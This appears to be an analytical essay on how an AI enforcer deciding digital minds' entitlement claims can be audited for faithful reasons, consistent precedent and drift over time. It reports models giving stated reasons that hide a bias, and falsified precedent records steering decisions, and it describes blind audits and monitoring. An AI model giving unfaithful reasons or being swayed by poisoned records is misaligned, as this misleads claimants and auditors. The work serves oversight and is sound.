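If predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 84 per cent with it, the gain is 20 per cent, because they make a fifth fewer errors. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests models have some access to what drives their decisions.

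However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. An enforcer that explained a ruling this way would have published a neutral principle for a biased decision.

More capable models may not solve the problem. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input to reverse their own decision, and their success rate was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling of model size. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among proprietary models. Sadhu and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter model they tested did best on Supreme Court cases but no better than smaller models on human rights cases.

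Designers may get more from controlling the order in which the enforcer works. *JPO* (2026) describes a way to train models to predict criminal judgments from written rationales. The model that wrote the rationales could see the verdict and at first reasoned backwards from it. When the researchers made it reason forwards from the facts, the trained model responded much more consistently after lawyers changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs. This supports making the enforcer record facts and factors before the outcome, as in Ruling 212.

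*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because asking for an explanation may influence the decision. That influence could be an advantage for an enforcer if having to write reasons makes its decisions depend on them. It also means auditors should test the enforcer while it writes full rulings, not in a quicker mode that returns only outcomes.

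### Changing only the cited fact

The most direct test of a stated reason is a counterfactual check. An auditor changes only the factor cited as decisive in the case file and has the enforcer decide again. Because the enforcer's decisions vary from run to run, the auditor needs many runs of each version. The auditor also runs a version with an irrelevant change, to measure how much any edit affects the decision. For Ruling 212, the results might look like this.

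| Version of the file | Grants in 100 decisions |
|---|---|
| Original | 92 |
| The original mind is liable for the copy's debts and offences | 28 |
| A different company hosts the copy | 91 |

These invented figures would support the stated reason. If the second version had won 90 grants, the reason would have been unsound. If the third had won only 50, the hosting company would have been influencing the enforcer without appearing in its reasons. The auditor can discover such an influence only by thinking to vary that factor.

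Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, shows why the irrelevant change is necessary. Small open models chose between several candidates, such as films, and said what a rejected candidate's profile lacked, for instance the date of the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. In one group of three models, for every choice that moved to the rejected candidate only after an unrelated sentence of the same length, about 3.6 moved only after the relevant one. A second group showed no clear effect. In a version with six candidates, the unrelated sentence moved the choice more often when it was added to the profile the model had criticised than to one it had never mentioned. Editing the part of a file that the enforcer has just discussed may therefore change its decision even if the edit is irrelevant.

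An auditor using this check can also reject a true reason. Suppose a claimant began as a copy and went through a long pause, and either fact alone would defeat the claim. The enforcer refuses the claim and cites the pause. When the auditor removes the pause from the case, the enforcer still refuses, because the claimant is still a copy. The pause was sufficient for the refusal but not necessary. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applies this distinction to language models' explanations. To test sufficiency, the auditor would keep the pause, remove the fact that the claimant began as a copy, and see whether the enforcer still refuses.

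Where any one ground is enough to refuse an application, refusals often rest on several. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 models explain the decisions of seven exact rule systems, including those for food assistance and public housing in the United States. In one case, a family had too many assets and owned a suitable home, and either fact barred it from public housing. The model mentioned only the assets. A family that acted on this explanation would reduce its assets, apply again and be refused again.

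In six of the seven systems, correcting any single ground would not have changed the outcome in at least 95 per cent of refusals with several grounds. In 92 to 99 per cent of such refusals, the strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough facts that changing them would have reversed the outcome. Their average fell to 84 per cent when there were four or more independent grounds. Telling models to list every ground raised the weaker models' rates by 14 to 61 percentage points. The enforcer should also list every ground, both for the claimant's sake and so that an auditor can remove the grounds one at a time and all together.

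Arunkumar's results also bear on how auditors should use AI reviewers. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the reviewers rated 84 to 89 per cent of explanations highly and barely distinguished the useful ones from the rest. The best reviewer distinguished them almost perfectly when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

Some edits produce nonsense, such as an exact copy that doesn't share its original's memories, and auditors can then look for two real claims that differ in only one or two facts, as Mayne and colleagues did with their patients and employees. A reason that passes the check may still rest on a bad interpretation. An enforcer could apply a meaning of "continuing" that has drifted far from the founding examples and still explain its decisions faithfully.

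### How general a reason should be

The enforcer could have given a broader reason in Ruling 212: "whoever answers separately for its own debts and offences is continuing." Or it could have given a narrower one: "an exact copy that has run without a break since its creation, and that creditors can sue alone, is continuing for this year's payment."

Broad reasons let people plan, so someone thinking of making a copy next year can work out whether the copy will receive a share. Broad reasons also leave later panels with fewer open choices, so they guard better against a chain of small extensions, provided no later panel can interpret them more narrowly. They also give auditors more predictions to test.

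Broad reasons are dangerous because they decide cases nobody was thinking about. A company answers separately for its own debts and offences, so the broad reason, read literally, would help companies that claimed a share. Schauer has warned in later work that judges who make rules while deciding a single case may wrongly take that case to be typical. Narrow reasons limit the harm from such mistakes. They also stay closer to what the parties agreed to, which was a text and some examples, not the enforcer's general theory of persons. But an enforcer that gave only narrow reasons would commit itself to very little.

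An enforcer can test a reason before adopting it, which human judges mostly cannot do. It could draft the broad version, apply it to every founding example and binding ruling, and narrow it until it contradicted none of them. It could then show both parties a few hundred invented claims that the resulting version would decide, including one from a company, and let them object before the ruling took effect. If the objections showed that the parties disagreed or hadn't thought about the matter, a narrow reason would be safer.

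### Who may read the rulings

Publishing every ruling could fail as a safeguard because there would be too many to read. If one in a thousand of forty billion copies disputed a payment each year, the enforcer would issue forty million rulings a year. If each ruling were 400 words long, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 500 years to read one year's rulings.

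The designers could instead publish only a selected set of binding rulings. People could read these, and both parties could examine each one before it took effect. But whoever selected them would greatly influence the rule, and drift could continue unnoticed in the unpublished rulings. For example, a binding ruling might refuse a share after a 400-day pause while the unpublished rulings increasingly granted one. Anyone who read only the binding set would believe that nothing had changed.

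A better arrangement would make few rulings binding but record all of them in the same form and make them searchable. Software could then sort them by factor and outcome, and people could read a random sample. If one ruling in a hundred ignored a precedent, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one such ruling. The enforcer should also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each ruling on the day of issue. This short code, computed from the text, reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if anyone alters them.

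Privacy is a stronger reason for holding something back. Removing names offers little protection when the facts are unusual. A copy also shares its original's memories, so publishing facts about the copy may expose the original, who never made a claim. The public version could list only the factors, the reason and the outcome. Auditors from both sides would still need the full facts under seal, because the enforcer could drift in how it turns facts into factors. Mondaq reports that the court in the European credit case recognised a similar need to balance the customer's right of access against trade secrets.

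Published reasons also tell people how to shape their claims. Arunkumar notes that listing every ground for a refusal can help an adversary probe a security system, but thinks that listing them all is better on balance for benefits, where applicants lose time and money if they learn only one ground. Secrecy would also be least effective against the claimants with the most to gain. Unlike a human with a single claim, an owner with thousands of copies could submit a test claim, change one fact at a time, and learn from eleven claims which of ten facts mattered on their own.

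After Ruling 212, owners will probably set up each new copy so that creditors can sue it alone. If the copies actually bear their own debts, they meet the condition and the owners have done nothing wrong. If an owner secretly guarantees every debt, the copies only appear to meet it. The enforcer can reduce this abuse by defining the factor as who actually bears the debt, rather than an outward sign such as the right to sue, which Ruling 96 relied on. It could also publish its reasons in full but show only the auditors how it detects hidden guarantees.

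## Getting an AI system to follow its own precedents

A published ruling can bind a later decision only if it reaches whoever makes that decision. Human judges study precedents and hear them from lawyers. For an AI system, a search program can find relevant rulings and supply them to the model each time it decides a case. Developers can also train the model on past rulings beforehand. A third method is to keep the model's instructions for interpreting the settlement unchanged, so that its interpretation of the text and the old rulings stays the same from year to year. An enforcer could combine these methods, but they fail in different ways and leave different evidence.

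### Looking up rulings for each claim

A search program usually first turns the text of every ruling into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. When a paused mind claims its share, the program finds the rulings closest to the claim and adds them to the model's input, along with the settlement's text and the facts of the claim.

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) compared deciding cases by precedent with applying written rules. People and language models predicted whether three Reddit communities would keep or remove a comment, and how toxic two groups of raters would find a post. In the precedent method, software retrieved up to 15 past cases for each new one, a person or model marked which ones were applicable precedents, and those precedents determined the outcome. For four of the five groups, this method matched the group's real decisions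 more often than applying the rules did, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models.

The people also decided freely after reading the same past cases. In those four groups, their free decisions were not clearly better than decisions based on the written rules, so the precedents helped only when they determined the outcome. The fifth group, the Reddit forum AmItheAsshole, showed the opposite pattern. Chen and Zhang did not test free decisions with language models, but their result is a reason to have a program derive the outcome from the precedents the enforcer accepts as applicable, instead of letting the enforcer read them and decide as it likes. The enforcer would keep some discretion, because it could distinguish an inconvenient ruling by marking it as not applicable.

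Searching by similarity is weak against slow drift. Suppose the enforcer has extended the accepted pause from 30 days to 300 in small steps, and one founding example is the refusal of a share after a two-year pause. Now a mind claims a share after pausing for 375 days. If the program ranks rulings by the difference in days, it will return every grant before the founding refusal, because even the 30-day grant is slightly closer. Chen and Zhang found that accuracy was erratic when the software retrieved only one or three cases, and here even a dozen might all come from this series of grants. The designers should therefore show the enforcer the relevant founding examples every time, however the search ranks them.

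### What precedents do to a model's decision

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated an experiment on professional judges by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The same was true of students who had taken part in the earlier experiment. The professional judges showed the opposite pattern, and prompting did not make GPT-4o behave like them. This is encouraging for an AI that must apply rules consistently to sympathetic people, but the experiment used only one invented case and a model that is now several generations old.

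A more recent paper, *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), examines how precedents produce their effect. The researchers gave models a refund or claims policy, a customer's request and three past cases. The main test used 65 requests under nine policies paraphrased from real ones, such as the refund rules of the computer game shop Steam. The requests were all close calls that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in some attempts and refused in others. Each past case was a copy of the request with a few facts changed so that it deserved either approval or refusal. The researchers showed these cases with true outcomes, false outcomes or none. The table gives the share of requests that DeepSeek approved.

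| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Past cases deserved approval | Past cases deserved refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| Not shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Refused | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded outcomes from refusal to approval raised the approval rate by 41.7 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna showed a similar effect of 32.7 points. A lawyer would expect much of this, since a claim should succeed if a weaker one did and fail if a stronger one did. DeepSeek approved 73.6 per cent of requests when a customer with a weaker claim had got a refund, and 5.6 per cent when a customer with a stronger claim had been refused. The result model of precedent, which compares only facts and outcomes, would support the same decisions. The models behaved this way even though they had been instructed to decide by applying the written policy.

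Other results are harder to defend. DeepSeek approved a request 26.2 percentage points less often beside three strong claims than beside three weak ones, even when the outcomes of those claims weren't recorded. Yao and colleagues suggest that the request may have looked worse by comparison. The effect was about as large on requests that human annotators would have approved as on those they would have refused, so it didn't just correct DeepSeek's mistakes.

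An enforcer with this habit could drift without announcing a new interpretation of the rules. As its case base filled with strong claims, the search would retrieve stronger claims alongside each borderline one, and the enforcer would grant fewer shares. An auditor could detect this by keeping a claim fixed and changing only the rulings that accompany it. The outcome should change when the auditor adds or removes a binding ruling, but not when the auditor swaps one irrelevant ruling for another.

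The recorded outcomes mattered mainly when the past cases closely resembled the request. When Yao and colleagues instead used near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of switching the outcomes fell from 42.7 points to 9, and the margin of error around 9 extended to zero. This could make the chain of pauses worse, because a 300-day grant is nearly a copy of a 375-day claim, while the founding refusal may involve very different facts.

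### Missed precedents and false records

A search can also fail to find the ruling that governs a claim. The enforcer should then report that it has found nothing relevant, but current models are bad at this. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from American court opinions that each cite an earlier case, and asked which of five holdings the case was cited for. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that the right answer was "none of these". Six language models chose one of the holdings in 38 to 86 per cent of these items.

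Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one chose a wrong holding in 30 per cent of the altered items, but it answered "none" in 26 per cent of the items where the right holding was present. The best combination accepted a language model's answer only when a decision model agreed, and sent all other cases to a person. This halved the wrong citations. An enforcer could use a similar check. Without one, a failed search would probably produce a ruling that cites the wrong precedent but looks well supported.

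Missed precedents can lead to further errors, because the enforcer may issue contrary rulings that later searches return as authority. Suppose 10,000 claims a year have a governing precedent and the search finds it 95 per cent of the time. The enforcer then decides 500 claims a year without the precedent. If it contradicts the precedent in 40 per cent of those, it adds 200 contrary rulings to the case base each year.

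If every ruling lists its factors and decisive reason in a fixed form, the enforcer has an advantage over an ordinary court, because a program can apply the reason model's test to each ruling and find exactly which ones are binding, without relying on similarity. It would miss a binding ruling only if someone had recorded a factor wrongly. Similarity search would still help with the earlier question of whether the facts amount to a factor, such as whether a 60 per cent overlap in memories counts as shared memory.

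Auditors could test the search by planting claims. They would take a binding ruling, write a new claim that falls under it but is worded quite differently, and check whether the program returns the ruling. Then they would remove the ruling from a copy of the case base and check whether the enforcer reports that it has no precedent.

The records may also be false. Yao and colleagues falsified a quarter of the outcomes in a store of past cases. DeepSeek's decisions shifted 18 points towards the false outcomes when the falsified cases were random, and 40 points when they were the cases that the search ranked highest. The researchers then had a model decide each retrieved case again and showed its answer in place of the recorded outcome. This reduced the shift to 10 points or less, though the method missed the target they had set in advance for their main measure.

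That repair may suit a refund desk, but it would defeat the purpose of precedent in an enforcer. If the enforcer's reading of "continuing" had drifted, it would decide the old cases again under the new reading and then cite those decisions as precedent. Checking each record against the cryptographic fingerprint published with the original ruling would expose tampering without having the enforcer decide the case again, but it would not reveal a ruling that was wrong from the start.

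### Training the model on past rulings

Developers can turn each ruling into a training example, with the facts as the input and the factors, reason and outcome as the answer. They then adjust the model's weights until it gives similar answers, so that it can decide cases without searching past rulings. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that training data guides a model much as precedent guides a judge. A judge finds a pattern in past cases and extends it to a new one, as a model does with its training data and a new prompt. Either may find several patterns that fit the past equally well, and must then rely partly on values to choose between them.

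Training a model on its precedents can teach it more than they support. For example, twenty decisions granting claims by briefly paused digital minds fit the rule that a short pause doesn't end continuation, but they also fit "digital minds usually win" and "grant claims about pauses". The outcomes alone don't determine which of these the model learns. Written reasons narrow the possibilities, but the model may still learn a broader rule than the reasons support.

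The fault would show up in claims that the rulings did not cover. Suppose developers train the enforcer on 500 rulings about short pauses, most of which granted the claim, and test it on unseen claims before and after training.

| Test claims | Granted before training | Granted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of less than 60 days | 80% | 98% |
| Pause of more than two years | 4% | 31% |
| Exact copy, never paused | 55% | 74% |
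| Company claiming a share | 0% | 0% |

The developers wanted the rise for short pauses. The rise for pauses of more than two years conflicts with a founding refusal, and the rise for copies has no basis in the rulings. An auditor who tested only short pauses would have called the training a success.

Caputo's comparison is weaker on what makes a precedent binding. He quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah's view that a system of precedent sometimes makes judges follow decisions they disagree with. Training changes what the model is inclined to decide, so successful training leaves no disagreement for precedent to overcome. Training also leaves no record of which ruling produced a given decision. An enforcer that looks up Ruling 212 can cite it, distinguish it or overrule it, and an auditor can delete it from a copy of the case base to see what changes. If the ruling was instead used to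 train the model, removing its influence may require retraining the model without it.

Errors also build up if each model learns from the previous model's rulings, just as they do when each ruling starts from the last. Developers could prevent this by training every model from the same starting weights on the same founding examples and early rulings, but the enforcer could then learn from its later rulings only by searching for them.

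### Fixing the interpretive instructions

Designers can also tell the model how to interpret the rules, for instance by following the ordinary meaning of the words or the purpose behind them. He et al. ran the most detailed experiment on whether such instructions make AI interpreters agree.

They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic had published for its Claude models, and drew 5,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of exchanges between people and a chatbot. A panel of five open models judged whether the chatbot's reply complied with a rule. The panel judged all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations, and the five most disputed rules on the full 5,000. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

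D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of interpreters that answer y, which is either yes or no. Entropy is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. An even split would give 1, but is possible only with an even number of models.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The panel disagreed most about the rule requiring responses to recognise a right to equality, where at least one model dissented in 94 per cent of conversations. For a rule on respecting freedom of thought and expression, the figure was only 21 per cent.

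The researchers then gave the whole panel one of twelve interpretive instructions, most adapted from the canons that American lawyers use to read statutes. The table shows the average entropy for the five most disputed rules, with no instruction and with whichever instruction worked best.

| Rule for the response | No instruction | Best instruction | Entropy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | Treat a list as complete | 0.55 |
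| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | Give every word some effect | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | Treat a list as complete | 0.43 |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | Follow the rule's purpose, or read its parts as compatible | 0.40 |
| Be cautious and conservative | 0.56 | Read the rule's parts as compatible | 0.42 |

Instructions clearly help, but a lot of disagreement remains, and no instruction suits every rule. Telling the models to follow a rule's purpose reduced entropy from 0.59 to 0.40 for the rule on assumptions but slightly increased it for the rule on human control. An instruction can also create disagreement where there was none. For the rule on humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve instructions removed more disagreement than it introduced.

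Leaving the instruction out also affects the result, because without one all five models tended to read rules broadly, in line with their purpose, although most read a few narrowly. The choice of instruction could decide the dispute over copied minds. An instruction to follow the plain words would probably favour the copies, while an instruction to follow the purpose would favour the humans. The parties should therefore negotiate the interpretive instructions as part of the settlement rather than leave them to engineers.

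### Rewriting a rule until interpreters agree

He and colleagues also tried rewording the rules. They simulated twelve interpreters by giving one model, Qwen2.5-32B, each of the twelve instructions in turn, and had a smaller model propose clearer wording. In one version, the smaller model saw three hard conversations, wrote ten revisions per round and kept the one with the lowest entropy, for up to ten rounds. In the other, they trained the smaller model by rewarding agreement among the interpreters and penalising large edits. The table shows the best revisions among those that a majority of seven human annotators accepted as keeping the original meaning.

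| Rule for the response | Entropy of the original | Entropy of the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and family | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

One dissenter among twelve interpreters gives an entropy of 0.41, so the rule on threats to humanity went from roughly one dissenter in every conversation to one in about every twelve conversations.

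Some revisions achieved agreement by replacing what the rule required with something else. Without a penalty for large edits, the smaller model turned the rule on long-term risks into a demand that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. The annotators accepted only one of the five revisions made this way. Accepted revisions can also change what a rule requires. The duty to oppose torture became a ban on promoting or condoning it, so a response that never mentions torture satisfies the new rule but arguably not the old one.

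Once a settlement is in force, such rewriting would be an amendment. The method is more useful before signing, when negotiators could run a draft through a panel of interpreters, find the claims the panel disagrees on, and settle them in the text or as founding examples. They would also see which clauses stay ambiguous because the parties themselves disagree.

All these figures measure disagreement between interpreters, not change over time. If the whole panel grants a paused mind's claim in the first year and refuses the same claim in the fortieth, entropy is 0 in both years although the rule's meaning has reversed. Low entropy makes drift easier to notice because there is less noise, but it doesn't rule drift out.

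### When a new model reads the old rules

Developers will eventually replace the model, and the replacement may read the same instructions and precedents differently. There is little direct evidence on how legal verdicts change between versions of a model. The panel tested by He and colleagues included two generations of Qwen and two of Gemma, but they measured disagreement across the panel as a whole. They did find that models differed in how readily an instruction changed their judgements, with Gemma 2 more sensitive than some others. The same instruction could therefore affect an old enforcer and its successor differently.

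A change of settings alone can greatly change how often a model approves requests. Yao and colleagues ran DeepSeek on 34 requests under invented policies, with and without a mode that lets it think before answering. When the model saw no precedents, thinking reduced its approval rate from 54.4 to 25 per cent. Thinking also reduced the effect of switching the precedents' recorded outcomes, from 55 points to 38. The requests were designed to be close calls, so the change would be smaller across all claims. Still, an enforcer that turned this mode on might refuse many borderline claimants it would have paid the day before, even though the rules and precedents were the same.

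Newer models are not reliably better at handling authority. Demir cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. The rate was higher for GPT-5.1 than for the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

*Not ready for the bench* (2025), a study of language models as legal interpreters, found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to very different conclusions. A new model, or new software around an old one, may change the format without anyone intending to change the law. The designers should keep the whole input constant, including the instructions, the layout and the order of the rulings.

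A change caused by an update would appear suddenly on the day of the switch, whereas a chain of precedents would usually cause gradual change. It is safest to check for the effects of an update before the switch, by giving both versions the same claims with the same rulings attached. One answer from each version would prove little, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) reports that when leading models were asked the same hard question 20 times, their answers sometimes favoured different parties.

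If the new version decides the test claims differently, the designers can adjust its instructions until it reproduces the old verdicts, but it may still differ on other claims. They could also let the old model keep deciding the claims on which the two versions disagree. That protects claimants from a sudden change, but it would be a poor solution if the old model were the one that had drifted.

### A court for an AI constitution

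In *Courts for AI Constitutions*, Darmon and Reed (2026) propose a human court inside an AI company to interpret the rules the company writes for its models. Users could flag responses that seemed to break a rule, and the model could flag cases where it was unsure. An AI system would sort these and pass a few new and important ones to the court, whose staff, perhaps five to seven people working full-time, would choose which of them to decide. Members of the public could submit arguments. The court would publish its decisions and reasons in plain language.

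The opinions would be used to train the next model, and current models could consult them while deciding. Darmon and Reed want the court inside the company partly because outsiders cannot change a model's weights. They expect training on each opinion to affect the model's whole behaviour, whereas the decisions of Meta's Oversight Board applied only to nearly identical posts. They cite research from Meta and Anthropic in which a few excellent examples led models to apply moral norms in very different cases. The same finding suggests a risk for an AI that enforces entitlement rules, because the model may generalise as widely from a mistaken opinion as from a good one.

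Darmon and Reed also want interpretation to evolve. They object that AI constitutions don't change between releases, and they want the court to re-examine existing principles frequently. That makes sense for a company whose rules are provisional and whose products change every few months. In a settlement that promises fixed entitlements, frequent re-examination would give the losing side in every dispute another chance to shift their meaning. Adding each opinion to the live collection immediately would also spread a mistake before either party could object.

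A settlement could keep the court but limit it to claims that no founding example or binding ruling settles. Its members would include both humans and digital minds. Their opinions would go into the searchable case base after a delay for objections, so everyone could see which ruling had influenced which decision. Developers would train new models on the founding examples alone. The enforcer would handle all other claims, and a program would reject any outcome that contradicted a binding ruling.

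People already review AI decisions one at a time. The American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, operates an AI arbitrator that drafts awards for a human arbitrator to review. This review can catch a misread contract or an invented citation. It is less suited to catching drift, because a reviewer who finds each draft sensible has no reason to compare it with one from ten years ago.

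## Measuring drift by deciding old cases again

Auditors could look for drift directly by having the enforcer decide an unchanged set of old cases again every year and comparing the outcomes with those of the founding year. Examination boards already do this with human markers, and their experience shows how the comparison can mislead.

### Re-marking old examination papers

Essay markers can become stricter or more lenient over the years, which testing specialists call rater drift. If average marks fall, the marks alone don't show whether pupils wrote worse or markers became harsher. McClellan (2010), in *Constructed-Response Scoring*, describes a check called trend scoring, in which this year's markers re-mark answers from an earlier year. She attributes drift to changes in training materials and emphasis, and to turnover among markers. An enforcer's case base, instructions and model can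 all change in similar ways.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American schoolchildren, uses trend scoring, in which markers re-mark old answers. In 2020 its markers re-marked 1,000 answers from 2012 for each of three reading questions set for nine-year-olds. *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*, published by NCES, the federal agency responsible for the test, reports that they gave exactly the original mark to 77, 93 and 83 per cent of the answers to the three questions.

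Some of the disagreement behind a rate of 77 per cent may not be drift, because two markers in the same year also disagree. NAEP measures same-year disagreement by having a second person mark 5 per cent of the answers in large state samples and 25 per cent in smaller national ones. NCES expects agreement across years to come within 8 per cent of the earlier same-year figure for questions with two or three possible marks, and within 10 per cent for those with four to six. The gap was one percentage point in the international TIMSS tests of mathematics at about age ten. TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2019 Within-Country Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items* gives an average same-year agreement of 98 per cent, and the centre's *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items* gives 97 per cent agreement with marks from the previous round.

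However, agreement rates don't show the direction of change, which an enforcer's auditors need to know. If 3 per cent of marks change, all of those marks might have fallen, or half might have risen and half fallen.

Studies that did examine the direction of drift have found little consistent drift. Li and Brown (2013), in *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections*, attributed the differences they found in an English-language test to random variation. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a scoring company's summary of research published in 2019, reports that essay markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect was less than one point on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points.

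Small changes can still matter to people near a boundary. In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, Yen, Ochieng and colleagues compared two years of a state test, using samples of about 1,200 and 2,000 pupils, and had the first year's answers re-scored. Adjusting for the markers' severity changed which pupils counted as proficient in writing, although the markers were not consistently harsher or more lenient across grades and subjects.

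These results are only weak grounds for expecting an enforcer to be stable. McClellan explains that markers must pass a test on answers with known marks at the start of every shift, which pulls them back towards a fixed standard. An enforcer that learns from its own rulings has no such check unless its designers add one.

### Choosing the anchor cases

An anchor case is a case that the auditors keep unchanged and have the enforcer decide again at intervals. The founders should assemble the set before the settlement takes effect, by adapting real disputes and inventing others with different pauses, backups and numbers of copies. Most should be close to the boundary of the rule, because a small change in the meaning of "continuing" can reverse a close case, whereas a deleted mind's claim will fail under almost any reading. McClellan notes that the control papers examination boards use don't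 represent borderline work, because experts choose them as clear examples of each mark. The founders should still include some clear cases, since a changed idea of the rule's purpose could reverse those too.

The founders could find borderline claims by having the enforcer decide several thousand candidates twenty times each and keeping those it sometimes grants and sometimes refuses. They should then discard these trial decisions and record new ones as the founding decisions, because using the same decisions both to choose the cases and as the baseline can make the enforcer appear to drift when it hasn't.

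Suppose there are 1,000 candidate cases. The enforcer grants 800 of them 95 per cent of the time and the other 200 only 5 per cent of the time, so deciding each case once should produce about 770 grants and 230 refusals. The founders want a balanced set, so they pick 200 of each. But about 40 of the 230 refusals were flukes in cases that the enforcer nearly always grants. If the same enforcer decides the chosen cases again the next day, about 41 refusals will become grants and only about 12 grants will become refusals. The auditors would report a drift of 7 percentage points towards granting claims, although the enforcer had not changed.

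*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that examination boards can make this mistake. The study simulated re-marking under 78,750 combinations of conditions, 1,000 times each. Taking equal numbers of old answers from each mark and comparing the old and new marks in the usual way produced far too many false alarms. Taking answers in proportion to how often each mark was originally given kept false alarms under control.

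A board may have good reasons to want more answers with rare marks, so Donoghue and Sgammato also test a remedy that works however the board chooses the answers. It requires each answer to have a second mark from the original year. The analysts take all the answers that first received, say, a 2, and compare their second marks with the marks that today's markers give. In the overnight example, deciding the cases a second time at the founding would also have turned about 41 of the 200 refusals into grants, so finding 41 later would be no evidence of drift. With this method, false alarms averaged about 2 per cent. Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same issues arise when a testing organisation compares two versions of an automated scoring program, which is closer to the enforcer's situation.

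The founders should record many independent decisions on each anchor case. A hundred would give a good estimate of how often the founding enforcer granted each claim. They should also store everything the model received, including its instructions and the rulings the search program supplied. The recorded outcomes are what the founding enforcer did, which may not be what the parties wanted. Anchor cases can therefore be used to detect changes in the enforcer, but checking whether it was right to begin with requires founding examples, whose outcomes the parties agreed on.

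### Deciding them blind, and more than once

The enforcer should decide anchor cases without knowing that they are part of an audit. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* describes how examination boards do this by having senior examiners mark a few "seed scripts" in advance, then placing them at random intervals among each marker's ordinary papers. According to Patz et al. (2002), boards monitor accuracy with papers that experts have marked in advance, and monitor consistency from year to year with "anchor papers" from earlier tests.

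Auditors could likewise slip anchor cases into the enforcer's ordinary work, but they would need more than a claim file. If the enforcer can look up claimants in a public register, each invented claimant needs an entry there. The payment system must block the share after the enforcer rules, and auditors must keep the ruling out of the case base so that nobody cites it.

The order of the cases matters too. *Marking consistency over time* reports research in which markers judged weak work more harshly after good work, and good work more favourably after weak work. DeepSeek's model behaved similarly when it was given a refund request beside stronger claims. Starting a new copy of the enforcer for each anchor case prevents one case from affecting the next.

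The auditors should also have the enforcer decide each case several times, to measure its noise. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call a similar exercise with people a noise audit. Two of them ran one at an insurance company, where several professionals assessed the same cases independently. To compare two underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. The median difference was 55 per cent, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Premiums of $800 and $1,400 differ by that much, since the $600 gap is 55 per cent of the $1,100 average. Claims adjusters differed by 43 per cent on what to pay for identical claims. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10 per cent.

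Kahneman says that judgments also vary within individuals (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise*, 2019). If the enforcer runs as exact copies with the same inputs, only this within-individual noise remains.

A noise audit needs no correct answer, which makes it useful for disputes over a word like "continuing". But like entropy between interpreters, it can't detect drift, because it measures only how much people disagree with each other. If every underwriter raised premiums by half, the two in the example would charge $1,200 and $2,100 and would still differ by 55 per cent.

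### Calculating net drift

The simplest comparison uses one founding decision and one current decision on each anchor case. Net drift is the share of cases that moved from refusal to grant, minus the share that moved from grant to refusal. Gross change is the two shares added together. If *b* cases moved to grant, *c* moved to refusal and there are *n* cases in all, then

net drift = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

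gross change = (*b* + *c*) ÷ *n*

The table shows invented results for 400 anchor cases in the settlement's twentieth year. The auditors compared the enforcer's decisions with the founding record, and then with a second set of decisions it made that year.

| Comparison | Moved to grant | Moved to refusal | Net drift | Gross change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year with year 20 | 34 | 14 | 5 points | 12% |
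| Year 20 with a repeat in year 20 | 14 | 14 | 0 points | 7% |

The repeat shows that about 28 cases would change even if the enforcer's interpretation stayed the same. An auditor who reported only the 12 per cent gross change would make the enforcer look less stable than it is, because more than half of that change is probably noise. The noise went equally in both directions, but the change since the founding year favoured claimants.

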